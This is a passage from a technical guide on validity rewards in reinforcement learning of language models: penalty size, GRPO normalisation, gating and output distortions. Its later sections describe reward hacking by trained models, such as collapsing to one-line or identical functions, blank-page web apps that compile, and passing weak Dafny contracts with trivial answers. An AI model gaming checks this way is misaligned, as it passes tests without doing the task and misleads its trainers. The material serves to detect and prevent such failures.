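| 10 valid instructions | −1.14 | −0.71 | +0.16 |
| 20 instructions, 2 invalid | −0.16 | −0.71 | −1.30 |
| 30 valid no-operations | +1.30 | +1.41 | +1.14 |

At λ = 1, the update discourages the short valid program more than the longer one with two errors. At λ = 20, it encourages the short program slightly and discourages the one with errors. The no-operations get the largest advantage in every column.

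Rewarding the share of valid instructions has a different problem. Suppose seven outputs in a group are perfect and the eighth has one invalid instruction out of fifty. Their scores are 1.00 and 0.98, but after division by the group's standard deviation, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would get if all fifty instructions were invalid. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this effect in recommender systems, where a fractional reward measured how many people had named a recommended item. In one run, the policy's divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally with the same kind of reward when training also controlled length, so the paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

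One remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch's scores, so that a group whose scores barely differ gets small advantages. But the size of a two-level penalty still has no effect on the advantages, because replacing −1 with −100 throughout the batch increases the standard deviation by the same factor as the gap between the two scores.

For the size of the penalty to matter, the trainer has to leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the important difference between GRPO and two of its popular variants is how they treat this standard deviation. Dr. GRPO subtracts the average but doesn't divide. In the group of four, the invalid output would then get −1.5 with a reward of −1 and −75.75 with a reward of −100. Switching algorithms also changes the size of the updates, even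 if the rewards stay the same. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one output in a group of eight differs from the rest and rewards are 0 or 1, omitting the division makes the advantages nearly three times smaller.

The effect of Δ relative to the KL penalty differs between PPO and GRPO. PPO usually includes the KL penalty in the reward, so raising Δ makes the KL penalty a smaller part of the total. Standardising the advantages afterwards doesn't undo that, so the ratio Δ/β still matters. GRPO usually puts the KL penalty in the loss, so it isn't divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. That division cancels Δ in the reward term, which leaves only β to control how far the policy can drift.

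The exponential formula therefore needs changing for GRPO. If v is the fraction of outputs that are valid, the gap between the advantages of valid and invalid outputs is 1/√(v(1 − v)), whatever scores the trainer chose. The gap is 2 when half the outputs are valid and about 10 when 99% are. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses repeated rounds of GRPO with a binary reward and a KL penalty. The success rate converges to a value above the reference model's that depends on the reference model's success rate and on β. For a trainer using GRPO with validity as the only reward, β is the number to tune. The size of the penalty for invalid output can matter again once the reward has a task component, because the reward can then take more than two values.

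### Choosing and sweeping λ

These results suggest doing some measurement and arithmetic before spending compute on a sweep.

1. Sample the starting model and record the share of invalid instructions, the share of entirely valid outputs and the distribution of lengths. Break the errors down by prompt and by position in the output, because averages can hide hard prompts and late errors.

2. Choose a target validity rate. It needn't be 100%. Wu and colleagues consider occasional syntactically incorrect instructions useful in GoldenFuzz, because they test how a processor handles unusual cases. A JSON generator whose output goes straight to another program has no such use for errors.

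3. Fix the output length if the task allows it. Otherwise, set a minimum and a maximum, and decide what an empty output scores.

4. Find out how the training code normalises rewards and advantages and where it applies the KL penalty. A quick test is to pass one batch of scores through the code with two different penalties. If the advantages come out the same and the KL penalty is in the loss, sweep β instead of λ.

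5. Choose a starting value. If the model controls its own length, λ should be above 1 and below 1/p, where p is the current invalid share. At 10% invalid, that allows anything between 1 and 10, and a λ of 5 leaves some margin. At 30% invalid, a λ of 5 would make each further instruction cost half a point on average. A λ of 2 would avoid this, and the trainer could raise it once errors had become less common.

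6. Sweep widely spaced values, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, with the same prompts, β and number of samples. Repeat each setting with several random seeds, and include a run with no penalty to show what the rest of the training does by itself.

When the length is fixed and training uses PPO, the KL formula gives another way to choose the starting value of λ. If the reference model's errors are independent, the best policy multiplies each instruction's odds of being valid by exp(λ/β). Reducing the invalid share from 10% to 1% multiplies the odds by 11, which requires a λ/β of 2.4, or a λ of 0.24 when β is 0.1. A weight below 1 is acceptable here because the model can't add instructions to raise its score. Training usually stops before reaching the best policy, so this value is better treated as a minimum.

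The trainer can't use mean reward to compare runs with different values of λ, because changing λ changes the scoring. A program of 20 instructions with two errors scores 16 at λ = 2, 10 at λ = 5 and −20 at λ = 20. The trainer should compare the validity rate per instruction and per output on held-out prompts, along with the length of the outputs, the number of distinct outputs and the divergence from the reference model. A sensible choice is the smallest λ that reaches the target without a marked change in length or variety. If two neighbouring values do equally well, the exact number probably doesn't matter much. If the results differ sharply, it's worth testing values in between and checking whether the model has begun to end its output early or pad it.

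Masud and colleagues recommend that papers report how sensitive their results are to reward weights. For a validity penalty, that means publishing the whole sweep, including failed runs. It also means reporting the rule on output length and the method of normalisation, because another team can't interpret a λ of 5 without them.

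## Combining validity with usefulness

Valid output isn't necessarily what the user wants, so most trainers add a task score to the checker's result. How they combine the two determines how much reward the model gets for a nearly correct answer with a syntax error, and for a valid but empty document.

### Four rules and three documents

Suppose a model has to copy ten facts from a receipt into a JSON document. The validity score is 1 if the document satisfies the schema and 0 if it doesn't, and the task score is the share of facts that are right. The model writes three documents. The first has nine facts right but lacks its closing brace. The second is valid but leaves every field blank. The third is valid and has all ten facts right.

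| Rule | Reward | Invalid, nearly right | Valid, blank | Valid, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5 × validity + 0.5 × task | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Penalty plus task reward | task, minus 1 if invalid | −0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Validity gate | validity × task | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Schedule, early in training | 0.8 × validity + 0.2 × task | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Schedule, late in training | 0.1 × validity + 0.9 × task | 0.81 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

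The first two rules are equivalent because doubling the weighted sum and subtracting 1 gives the penalty version, so GRPO would compute identical advantages from either. Both score the blank document slightly higher than the nearly right one, and a penalty below 0.9 would reverse that order. The schedule reverses it during training, but syntax errors could return if the validity weight falls too far.

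All this assumes that the task scorer can process a broken document, but many can't. If the scorer has to parse the JSON first, the nearly right document gets a task score of 0, so the weighted sum gates the task score on validity even if the trainer didn't intend it to. A scorer that compares raw text can still give credit for broken output, as can a language-model judge or a simulator that skips illegal instructions.

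The gate's weakness is that it gives invalid and blank outputs the same reward, zero, so the model learns nothing from a group that contains only these. Adding a small penalty for invalid outputs makes them score lower than blank ones.

### Testing a gate against a penalty

Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, compared two ways to penalise broken rules. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model to write Python programs that choose the most valuable set of items under strict rules, for example that certain pairs can't go together. The reward was a weighted sum, with 0.1 for format, 0.2 for checks on the code and 0.7 for the value of the chosen set. In the gated version, a set that broke any rule earned none of the 0.7. In the other version, each broken rule took a fixed amount off the value score, which could not fall below zero.

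Over three runs of each method, the programs trained with the gate returned a set that obeyed every rule 97.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for those trained with the penalty. A likely reason is that ignoring a rule allows sets of higher value, so a rule-breaking set could keep much of its reward after the deduction.

The model still got enough feedback despite the gate, because many of its outputs obeyed the rules from the start. Of 1,284 groups of 64 outputs, 86% contained at least one valid output. The average number of valid outputs per group rose from about 23 early in training to 51 near the end. A model that almost never produces valid output would get little feedback under the same gate.

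The 40-point difference may not carry over to other tasks. The rules concerned the programs' answers, not their syntax. Also, when Massoudi and colleagues changed only how they scaled the value score, the gated version's success rate fell to 70.4% and varied widely between runs.

A gate also helps when the task scorer can give credit to malformed output. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do office work and deliver files such as spreadsheets and Word documents. A language model playing the user scored each file against a list of criteria. Some outputs were plain Markdown text saved with a .docx extension, which Word can't open as a document, but a judge that looked only at the text could still give them partial credit. Tan and colleagues therefore multiplied the judge's score by 1 if the file was valid and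 by 0 if it was missing or malformed.

With the gate, training reward rose steadily. Without it, reward collapsed after step 40 and the model's word choice became much more random. The paper presents this as evidence that the gate prevents reward hacking, but a model that exploits a loophole should get more reward. The collapse suggests that training also became unstable, perhaps because the judge scored malformed files inconsistently. The comparison covers one model and one set of tasks, and it shows that the gate helped there but doesn't fully explain why.

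### How a large penalty drowns the task signal

Suppose a group of eight outputs contains three right answers that score 1, four valid but wrong answers that score 0, and one invalid output. The table shows the advantages GRPO computes when the invalid output scores 0, −1 or −10.

| Score if invalid | Right | Valid but wrong | Invalid | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (gate) | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 2.07 |
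| −1 | +1.13 | −0.38 | −1.89 | 1.51 |
| −10 | +0.54 | +0.25 | −2.62 | 0.29 |

With a penalty of 10, the update hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It also makes the wrong answers more likely, because they score above the group's average of −0.875. This happens whenever the number of invalid outputs times the penalty exceeds the number of right answers, which in this group means any penalty above 3. Early in training, a group might have three invalid outputs and one right answer, and then any penalty above 1/3 makes valid but wrong answers more likely.

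Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which keeps the gap at 1. But the invalid output then gets an advantage of −9.1, nearly five times the size of a right answer's +1.9, so it still dominates the update.

A large penalty does damage only in groups that contain an invalid output. If 1% of outputs are invalid, about 8% of groups of eight contain one, so the penalty does little harm. If 20% are invalid, 83% of groups do. A large penalty does most harm when the model makes many errors, which is also when a trainer is most tempted to use one.

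### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different remedy, called group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation. The method normalises each reward separately within the group, then adds the normalised rewards together, applying any weights at that step. A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the advantages at a stable size.

The motivating example for GDPO is a group of two outputs scored with two pass-or-fail rewards. If one output fails both tests, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the other passes one or both. With GDPO, the advantages are twice as large when the other output passes both tests as when it passes only one.

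In the group of eight above, GDPO would normalise validity and correctness separately. Before the final step, a right answer gets +1.67, a wrong one −0.40 and the invalid output −3.42, whether the penalty is 1 or 10. If every group in the batch looked like this one, the final gap between right and wrong would be 1.28. Without GDPO, the gap is much smaller with a penalty of 10 (0.29) but slightly larger with a penalty of 1 (1.51). GDPO therefore protects against a badly chosen scale, but a trainer who has already chosen a modest penalty may gain little from it.

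Other work gives similar reasons for using the method. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, notes that when rewards are simply added together, the one that varies most can dominate whatever its weight. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that when every output in a group has the right format, the format reward's standard deviation is zero, and a small constant in the denominator keeps the calculation stable.

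Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calls. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward, which scored the choice of tool and arguments, ranged from −3 to 3. Each figure is an average over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct tool calls | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
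| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a model twice as large, the gains over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points for correct calls and 0.6 for format. The 0% result shows the risk of dropping the division to make the size of a penalty count. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to unstable training. The scales of the two rewards may also have contributed, since groups that differ only in format produce small updates without the division.

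The second test rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The length limit resembles a validity rule, because a program can check it and a model can satisfy it without solving anything. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

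Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of the model trained with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The model had scored 55.4% before any of this training, so training with the plain length reward had made it less accurate.

This gate reverses a validity gate, since an output can earn the reward for form only if it is correct. That makes sense for length, because a correct answer can be too long. It would be pointless for JSON if only valid documents can count as correct, because every correct document would also earn the validity reward, which would then add no information.

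The third test used the reward closest to a compiler reward. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, with and without an extra reward for code that compiled and ran without crashing. With GDPO, the extra reward reduced the rate of compilation failures and crashes on all four test collections, in one case from 13.2% to 2.5%. But the share of test cases passed also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. With GRPO, that share rose on three collections and fell on one. When both methods used the extra reward, the resulting models passed almost the same share of test cases, and GDPO's advantage was mainly in fewer crashes and shorter responses.

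*What Broke & Why* reports four attempts with variants of GDPO, none of which beat a single gated reward. The book attributes this to normalising each reward separately, which weakened the signal from correctness, and advises giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. The evidence is anecdotal, since one run ran out of memory and another was unstable or crashed.

### Rewards for JSON in practice

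*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can read an image, such as a menu or a chart, and fill in a JSON document that follows a given schema. The results show a large gap between validity and correctness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, satisfied the schema 98% of the time, but only 19% of its documents matched the reference answer in full, even with some tolerance for small differences.

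For training, they combined a small penalty with a task score:

reward = −0.1 if the output is not valid JSON

reward = α × (share of fields right)² otherwise

The multiplier α is 1 if the document satisfies the schema and 0.8 if it doesn't. JSON that parses but contains nothing right scores 0, only slightly more than a syntax error, so parsing alone adds little. Because the share of correct fields is squared, the reward rises faster as the share grows. Going from 80% to 90% of fields right adds 0.17, while going from 10% to 20% adds 0.03. The schema rule is a soft gate and a rather weak one, since a document that breaks the schema with 90% of fields right scores 0.648, just above the 0.64 for a compliant one with 80% right.

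Feng and colleagues then compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Satisfies schema | Fields right | Whole document right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.7% | 45.6% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, 14,000 examples | 72.0% | 47.1% | 4.9% |
| Supervised, 14,000 examples | 81.3% | 54.9% | 6.5% |
| Supervised, 50,000 examples | 85.8% | 56.5% | 7.1% |
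| Supervised, 50,000, then reinforcement learning | 86.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |

Reinforcement learning raised schema compliance by 13 points but the share of correct fields by only 1.5, even though the task score made up nearly all of the reward. Supervised training on the same number of examples did better on every measure. Feng and colleagues suggest that a small model learns less from its own attempts than from answers written by much stronger models, as the supervised examples were. They used mirror descent policy optimization for reinforcement learning, so PPO or GRPO might have given different results. They also did not vary the reward to test whether the −0.1 or the squaring helped.

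The field score counts how many of the reference answer's fields the model got right and ignores any extra ones, so a model can add invented fields without losing reward unless the schema forbids them.

In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write recipes as JSON, using a reward that was a weighted sum of five parts. Valid JSON earned 1 point, and including all required keys earned another. Markdown formatting was worth up to 0.4, and overlap with the reference recipe up to 0.5. A recipe of the wrong length lost 0.01.

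Form therefore accounts for 2.4 of the 2.9 available points. A valid document with every key but no correct values would score 2.4, while one with every key and 90% overlap but a missing brace would score 1.85. The Markdown part can also conflict with the validity part, because a JSON parser rejects a document wrapped in a Markdown code block unless the script removes the wrapper first.

| Reward | Valid JSON | Structural accuracy | Content accuracy |
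|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Without the validity part | 68.3% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Without the required-keys part | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0% |
| Without the Markdown part | 88.2% | 87.1% | 84.2% |

Removing the validity part of the reward lowered validity by 24 points, and removing the part for required keys halved structural accuracy. Content accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points throughout. Each of these two parts mostly improved what it measured, which is good evidence that a validity reward works as intended but little evidence that it improves the content. Hu and Wu did not report a run without the correctness part, which would have shown whether that part contributed anything.

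In Hu and Wu's experiment, reinforcement learning beat supervised training, which produced valid JSON only 72.1% of the time. The difference from *SO-Bench* may come from the task. Hu and Wu trained on a fixed recipe format with few examples, so the model mainly had to learn one structure. *SO-Bench* pairs each image with its own schema, and the model also has to read the image correctly.

Their comparison with PPO is less reliable. They report 89.1% structural accuracy for PPO and 89.7% for GRPO, and describe training the PPO baseline with LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added weights. But in their limitations, they list PPO with LoRA as a baseline they did not include.

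### Fading the validity reward

Hu and Wu found that a model can learn to write valid output first and useful output afterwards without a schedule, although the usual argument for a schedule is that models should learn in this order. They kept the reward weights fixed throughout training. JSON validity rose quickly during the first 100 steps, and content improved more gradually over the next 150. The models in the length experiments also learned the easier reward first, but at the expense of accuracy.

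There is little direct evidence for fading. Massoudi and colleagues kept the gate in place while gradually removing a bonus for code that took account of how the items were connected, but they did not isolate the effect of the fading. ChatFuzz made the same kind of change abruptly, replacing the disassembler's reward with one for coverage.

With GRPO, lowering the validity reward's weight may also fail to weaken it. If every output in a group has the same task score, only validity varies, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight, just as it cancels the size of a two-level penalty. On hard prompts where every answer is wrong, the validity reward therefore stays at full strength until its weight is zero or too small to register numerically.

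*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in agents that received an extra reward for their predictions. Performance collapsed after the weight on that reward had faded to about 0.068, and the collapse looked the same as without fading. Runs with constant weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 also collapsed. A trainer who wants to fade a validity reward under GRPO should therefore normalise over the batch, or switch the reward off at a chosen step. If the task reward is still gated on validity afterwards, invalid output still gets no reward.

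### CovRL-Fuzz: penalties and coverage together

Eom, Jeong and Kwon combined validity and usefulness in CovRL-Fuzz, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, the programs that run a web page's code. They described it in *CovRL* in early 2024 and presented the work that September as *Fuzzing JavaScript Interpreters with Coverage-Guided Reinforcement Learning for LLM-Based Mutation* (2024). CovRL-Fuzz blanks out parts of an existing test program and has a language model with 220 million parameters fill them in. The engine then checks the result by running it.

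A syntax error scores −1. A semantic error, such as using a variable that doesn't exist, scores −0.5. A program that runs without error scores between 0.5 and 1 depending on its coverage, with more credit for parts of the engine that few earlier tests reached. Replacing a semantic error with a working program therefore adds at least 1 point, while the best and worst working programs differ by at most 0.5.

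Eom and colleagues trained a second network to predict these scores and used its predictions, rather than the scores themselves, in the PPO update. This brings back the prediction errors that a checker is supposed to remove, even though the real score was available for every test. Their pseudocode also adds a test to the training data only if it reached new code, so many invalid tests would never have led to a penalty.

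Over 24 hours, CovRL-Fuzz covered more code than six rival configurations on all four engines tested. On V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, its valid tests reached 75,240 edges (jumps between blocks of the engine's code), compared with 44,324 for the next best. It found 13 distinct bugs across the engines, while no rival found more than four. But between 49% and 59% of its tests contained errors, and on two engines a rival had a lower error rate. Such errors are tolerable in fuzzing because the fuzzer can just run another test.

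Shorter experiments on V8, each lasting five hours and repeated five times, give a better idea of what the reward contributed.

| How the fuzzer changed its tests | Tests with errors | Edges covered |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 88.8% | 53,936 |
| InCoder, an existing code model | 49.1% | 47,385 |
| CodeT5+, the model used in CovRL-Fuzz, before fine-tuning | 62.7% | 56,576 |
| CodeT5+ after supervised training | 74.9% | 61,947 |
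| CodeT5+ rewarded only for new coverage | 71.8% | 57,735 |
| CodeT5+ with the error penalties and a simpler coverage reward | 74.2% | 61,331 |
| CodeT5+ with the full reward | 61.5% | 74,574 |

InCoder made by far the fewest errors but covered the least code, even less than random changes did. Eom and colleagues think such models fill the gaps with predictable code, which is valid but exercises familiar parts of the engine.

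The error penalties alone can't explain the final result. The simpler coverage reward used the same penalties of −1 and −0.5, but scored a test by how much of the known coverage it reached, without favouring rarely reached code. It did about as well as supervised training in both columns. Only the version that favoured rarely reached code substantially improved both. On three of the four engines, the reward for new coverage, which had no separate error penalty, led to fewer errors than the simpler coverage reward with its penalties.

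Training for longer produced more valid tests but reduced coverage. With one pass over the data in each fuzzing cycle, 61.5% of the tests on V8 contained errors and the fuzzer covered 74,574 edges. With three passes, 56.9% contained errors and the fuzzer covered 69,517 edges. Eom and colleagues attribute the lower coverage to overfitting, which made the tests less varied, and they chose a single pass.

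## How validity rewards distort outputs, and how to detect it

A validity rate can rise because the model makes fewer mistakes in the kind of output it wrote before, or because it switches to output in which mistakes are rare, such as very short programs. The checker's score is the same either way, so a trainer has to measure something else to tell the two apart.

### Shorter outputs

The clearest example comes from Korbak and colleagues, who trained a 117-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture on about 713,000 short Python functions from GitHub. When the model wrote functions without a prompt, 56% compiled. They then fine-tuned it with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. Each function earned 1 point if it compiled and 0 if it didn't. This run had no KL penalty.

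The compile rate rose quickly, but most of the functions became one-liners that returned an attribute or called a single method. Their syntax trees also shrank. A syntax tree is a parser's breakdown of a program into nested parts, and its node count roughly measures the program's complexity without being inflated by long variable names.

Two standard measures wrongly suggested that variety had increased. Distinct-1 measures how rarely an output repeats its own tokens, and Self-BLEU-5 measures how much different outputs overlap. Korbak and colleagues attributed the result to short outputs, since a one-line function has little room to repeat anything. When they counted how often each token appeared across 1,000 samples, they found that many of the rarer tokens had disappeared. A trainer should therefore compare variety only between outputs of similar length, or count tokens over a whole batch.

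A fall in average output length is a warning sign, but removing the starting model's invalid outputs would by itself lower the average, as explained earlier. If the trained model's outputs are much shorter than the starting model's valid outputs, training has done more than remove errors. The most direct remedy is to fix the output length or set a minimum.

### Empty outputs

A blank program is valid Python, so Wang and colleagues gave CompCoder, their Python generator, the safeguards described earlier: a KL penalty, a minimum length and a rule that blank output counts as a failure. In their main test, the model had to supply the last 25 tokens of a Python function, and the minimum was also 25, so it couldn't gain by stopping early. When the model wrote whole programs from descriptions, the minimum was 96 tokens, below the 128 to 170 tokens of the reference programs.

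When the model had 25 tokens to complete, the share of functions that compiled rose from 46.84% to 94.48%. Edit similarity, which reflects how many single-character changes would turn the output into the original code, barely changed, from 64.47 to 64.53. Widespread blank or trivial output would probably have lowered it. Edit similarity doesn't measure whether the code works. Wang and colleagues say they would like to use unit tests in future.

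Reinforcement learning produced only part of the gain. The rest came from the system's classifier, which improved the model through joint training and selected among five candidate completions.

| Added to the starting model | Compiles | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.84% | 64.47 |
| Classifier during training | 64.88% | 65.46 |
| Reinforcement learning | 76.48% | 64.71 |
| Reinforcement learning and classifier during training | 83.14% | 64.43 |
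| Classifier during training and for choosing the output | 81.96% | 65.24 |
| All of these | 94.48% | 64.53 |

Reinforcement learning alone raises the compile rate by about 30 percentage points, but by only 12.5 when the classifier is already in full use. The comparison doesn't cover the safeguards, so it can't show whether the KL penalty, the minimum length or the rule about blank output mattered most.

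These rules catch only text that is blank or too short. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) describes a model that wrote small web applications and got its reward from a compiler and a linter, a program that looks for common coding faults. About 74% of the applications compiled but displayed a blank page. In one example, the model wrote a container, a heading and a couple of labelled input boxes, followed by repeated, meaningless tokens. The problem disappeared when a language model was added to read the code and score whether it did the task. Loading each page automatically and testing whether anything appears might take less compute as a first check, though a model could probably pass it with just a heading.

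### Repetitive outputs

Korbak and colleagues also tried a reward intended to keep the code ordinary. A function that compiled earned the probability the starting model gave it, and one that didn't compile earned 0. For a while nothing improved. Then the compile rate jumped to 100%, because the model was writing the same function every time. All 16 samples printed in the paper are the same two-line function for setting an owner's ID.

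The reward itself encourages this collapse. Suppose only three valid functions exist, with starting probabilities of 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, and the reward for each is its starting probability. A policy that writes them in their original proportions gets an average reward of 0.0023, while one that always writes the most common function gets 0.003. Unless something else in the objective discourages it, a policy maximises its average reward by always choosing the highest-scoring output.

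Korbak and colleagues avoided the collapse by using the same product as a distribution to match instead of a score to maximise. If a(x) is the starting model's probability of function x and b(x) is 1 for a valid function and 0 for an invalid one, the target is:

p(x) = a(x) × b(x) / Z

Z is the starting model's validity rate, 0.56 here, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The target is the starting model with its invalid outputs removed, which is also what the best policy under a KL penalty approaches as the penalty gets weaker. To train towards it, they used KL-DPG (KL-adaptive distributional policy gradient), which samples functions from a policy q and gives each one this weight in the update:

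weight = a(x) × b(x) / q(x)

The sampling policy q starts as a copy of the original model, and the algorithm replaces it with the newly trained policy whenever that policy gets closer to the target. An invalid function gets zero weight. A valid function's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under q. If the original model writes a valid function with probability 0.002, the weight is 0.5 when q writes it with probability 0.004 and 2 when q writes it with probability 0.001. Valid functions that q writes too rarely therefore get more weight in training than those it writes too often.

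KL-DPG raised the compile rate and kept the functions varied, though they became slightly shorter and simpler. The model also became slightly better at predicting held-out code and broke Python's style rules less often. Several of the printed samples still don't compile, so the method traded some validity for variety.

The original KL-DPG works only without prompts, because Z differs from prompt to prompt. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, estimated Z separately for each prompt. They gave a 125-million-parameter model the name and arguments of a Python function and asked for the body. The compile rate rose from about 40% to about 65%, and the outputs' length and tree size stayed close to the original model's.

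Loss of variety remains a problem with newer algorithms. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, with a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. On one problem, the version trained with GRPO wrote 16 identical proofs. Overall, it solved many more problems than the starting model when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had 16, because the starting model's attempts differed more. GenHuzz's repetitive instructions, described earlier, show a similar loss of variety in processor tests.

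This result qualifies the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. In theory, that policy keeps valid outputs in their original proportions. But when the penalty is weak, the update comes almost entirely from the reward, which is the same for every valid output, so training can settle on a few of them. Kruszewski and colleagues turned off the KL penalty in their standard GRPO run, which left nothing to preserve variety.

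Their alternative, α-DPG, has a setting α that controls how much the update favours neglected outputs. For an output with target probability p and policy probability π, the reward before they subtract the group average is:

(p/π)^(1 − α) − 1

They cap it at 10 to keep training stable. The table shows what the formula gives for four kinds of output.

| Output | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
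| Valid, written a quarter as often as in the target | +3.00 | +1.00 | +0.001 |
| Valid, written as often as in the target | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Valid, written four times as often as in the target | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.001 |
| Invalid | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

At α = 0, the method is equivalent to KL-DPG and strongly favours neglected outputs. At α = 0.999, all valid outputs get almost the same reward, as they do with an ordinary pass-or-fail checker. In the experiments, models trained with α = 0.25 solved the most problems in 256 attempts, while those trained with values near 1 did best on a single attempt. Plain GRPO with a fairly strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) also kept most of the hard problems solvable, so a trainer might try that before changing the algorithm.

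### Why CompCoder avoided the collapse

Korbak's model learned to write one-liners, while CompCoder's output still resembled real code, even though the two had similar checkers and similar starting rates. Several differences could explain this. CompCoder completed existing functions and had a minimum length and a KL penalty. In every epoch, it also returned to supervised training on real code, which used all the training data, while the reinforcement learning stage used only 5%.

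When Korbak and colleagues prompted the model with a function's name and arguments, REINFORCE still made the functions shorter, so a prompt alone doesn't prevent shortening. When they added a KL penalty, the functions became longer but had smaller syntax trees and severe repetition. A KL penalty is therefore not a reliable safeguard by itself, at least in the adaptive form they used, which changes β during training.

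The remaining explanations are the short completion, the minimum length and the supervised training. A model that has to write exactly the last 25 tokens of a function has few ways to simplify it. PPOCoder's results on the same kind of task support this, since its share of exact matches also barely changed. The regular supervised training probably helped too, because it kept pulling the model back towards real code. Wang and colleagues credit it with keeping the KL penalty within a small range. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, so copying only the KL penalty from CompCoder would be unwise.

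The two groups also measured different things. Edit similarity would show whether a model wrote the same ending for every function, but not whether it had lost variety across repeated samples from the same prompt, so CompCoder may have lost some of that variety undetected.

### Valid outputs that miss the point

Some outputs are a normal length, vary from prompt to prompt and pass a strict check, but still don't do the task. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found this with Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that a program meets a written contract. If the contract doesn't fully specify the task, a program can pass without doing it.

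Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming problems, each with a contract already written. A program that met its contract scored 1, one that built but failed verification scored 0.1, and anything else scored 0. The script also gave no reward to programs that changed the contract or used commands that switch off verification. Training used no KL penalty. On 265 held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

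Tan then read the outputs for the five problems that the training run had logged, and found three patterns.

- Some contracts were too weak. One problem about packing cowbells required only that the answer be zero or more, so the model returned 0.
- Some contracts gave away the solution. A problem about the usable area of a farm included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model simply called it.
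- Some outputs settled into templates that built but did not verify, which earned the 0.1.

The warning signs were a rapid fall in the amount of code the model added and outputs that hardly changed between checkpoints. Only five problems were logged, too few to show how much of the gain came from such shortcuts. The reward scale limits how much the templates could have contributed. Even if every failed program had earned 0.1, an average of 0.581 would require at least 53% of the programs to verify. The increase therefore came mostly from programs that met their contracts, though some of those contracts were too weak.

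To repair the data, Tan had a language model rate a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny problems for difficulty, faithfulness to the description and whether the contract gave away the solution. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 problems. Only 196 of the 677 problems in the first experiment's source remained, although some were removed just for being too easy. A new model trained on the filtered problems reached a held-out reward of 0.247, which then fell to 0.097. Tan takes the lower scores as a sign that reward now reflects real ability more closely. That is plausible, but the new problems were also harder and required a different output format, and the filter doesn't explain why the reward fell later in training. In a further experiment, the model could see the verifier's errors and try up to four times, and the share of problems solved rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

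In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on the reverse task, writing a contract for an existing Dafny program. The easiest exploit is the contract "ensures true", which every program satisfies. Their reward gives 0.05 for output that contains a Dafny file, 0.15 more if it compiles, 0.30 more if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for the quality of the contract. Without a special rule, "ensures true" would score 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would score 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give obviously empty contracts zero.

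That rule can't catch every weak contract, so the last part of the reward uses negative tests. The system runs the program on an input, records the output and changes it to something wrong. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list returns 5 for the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, and a negative test might replace the 5 with 100. A contract that only requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list would accept 100, but one that also requires the result to be in the list would reject it. The reward rises with the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects.

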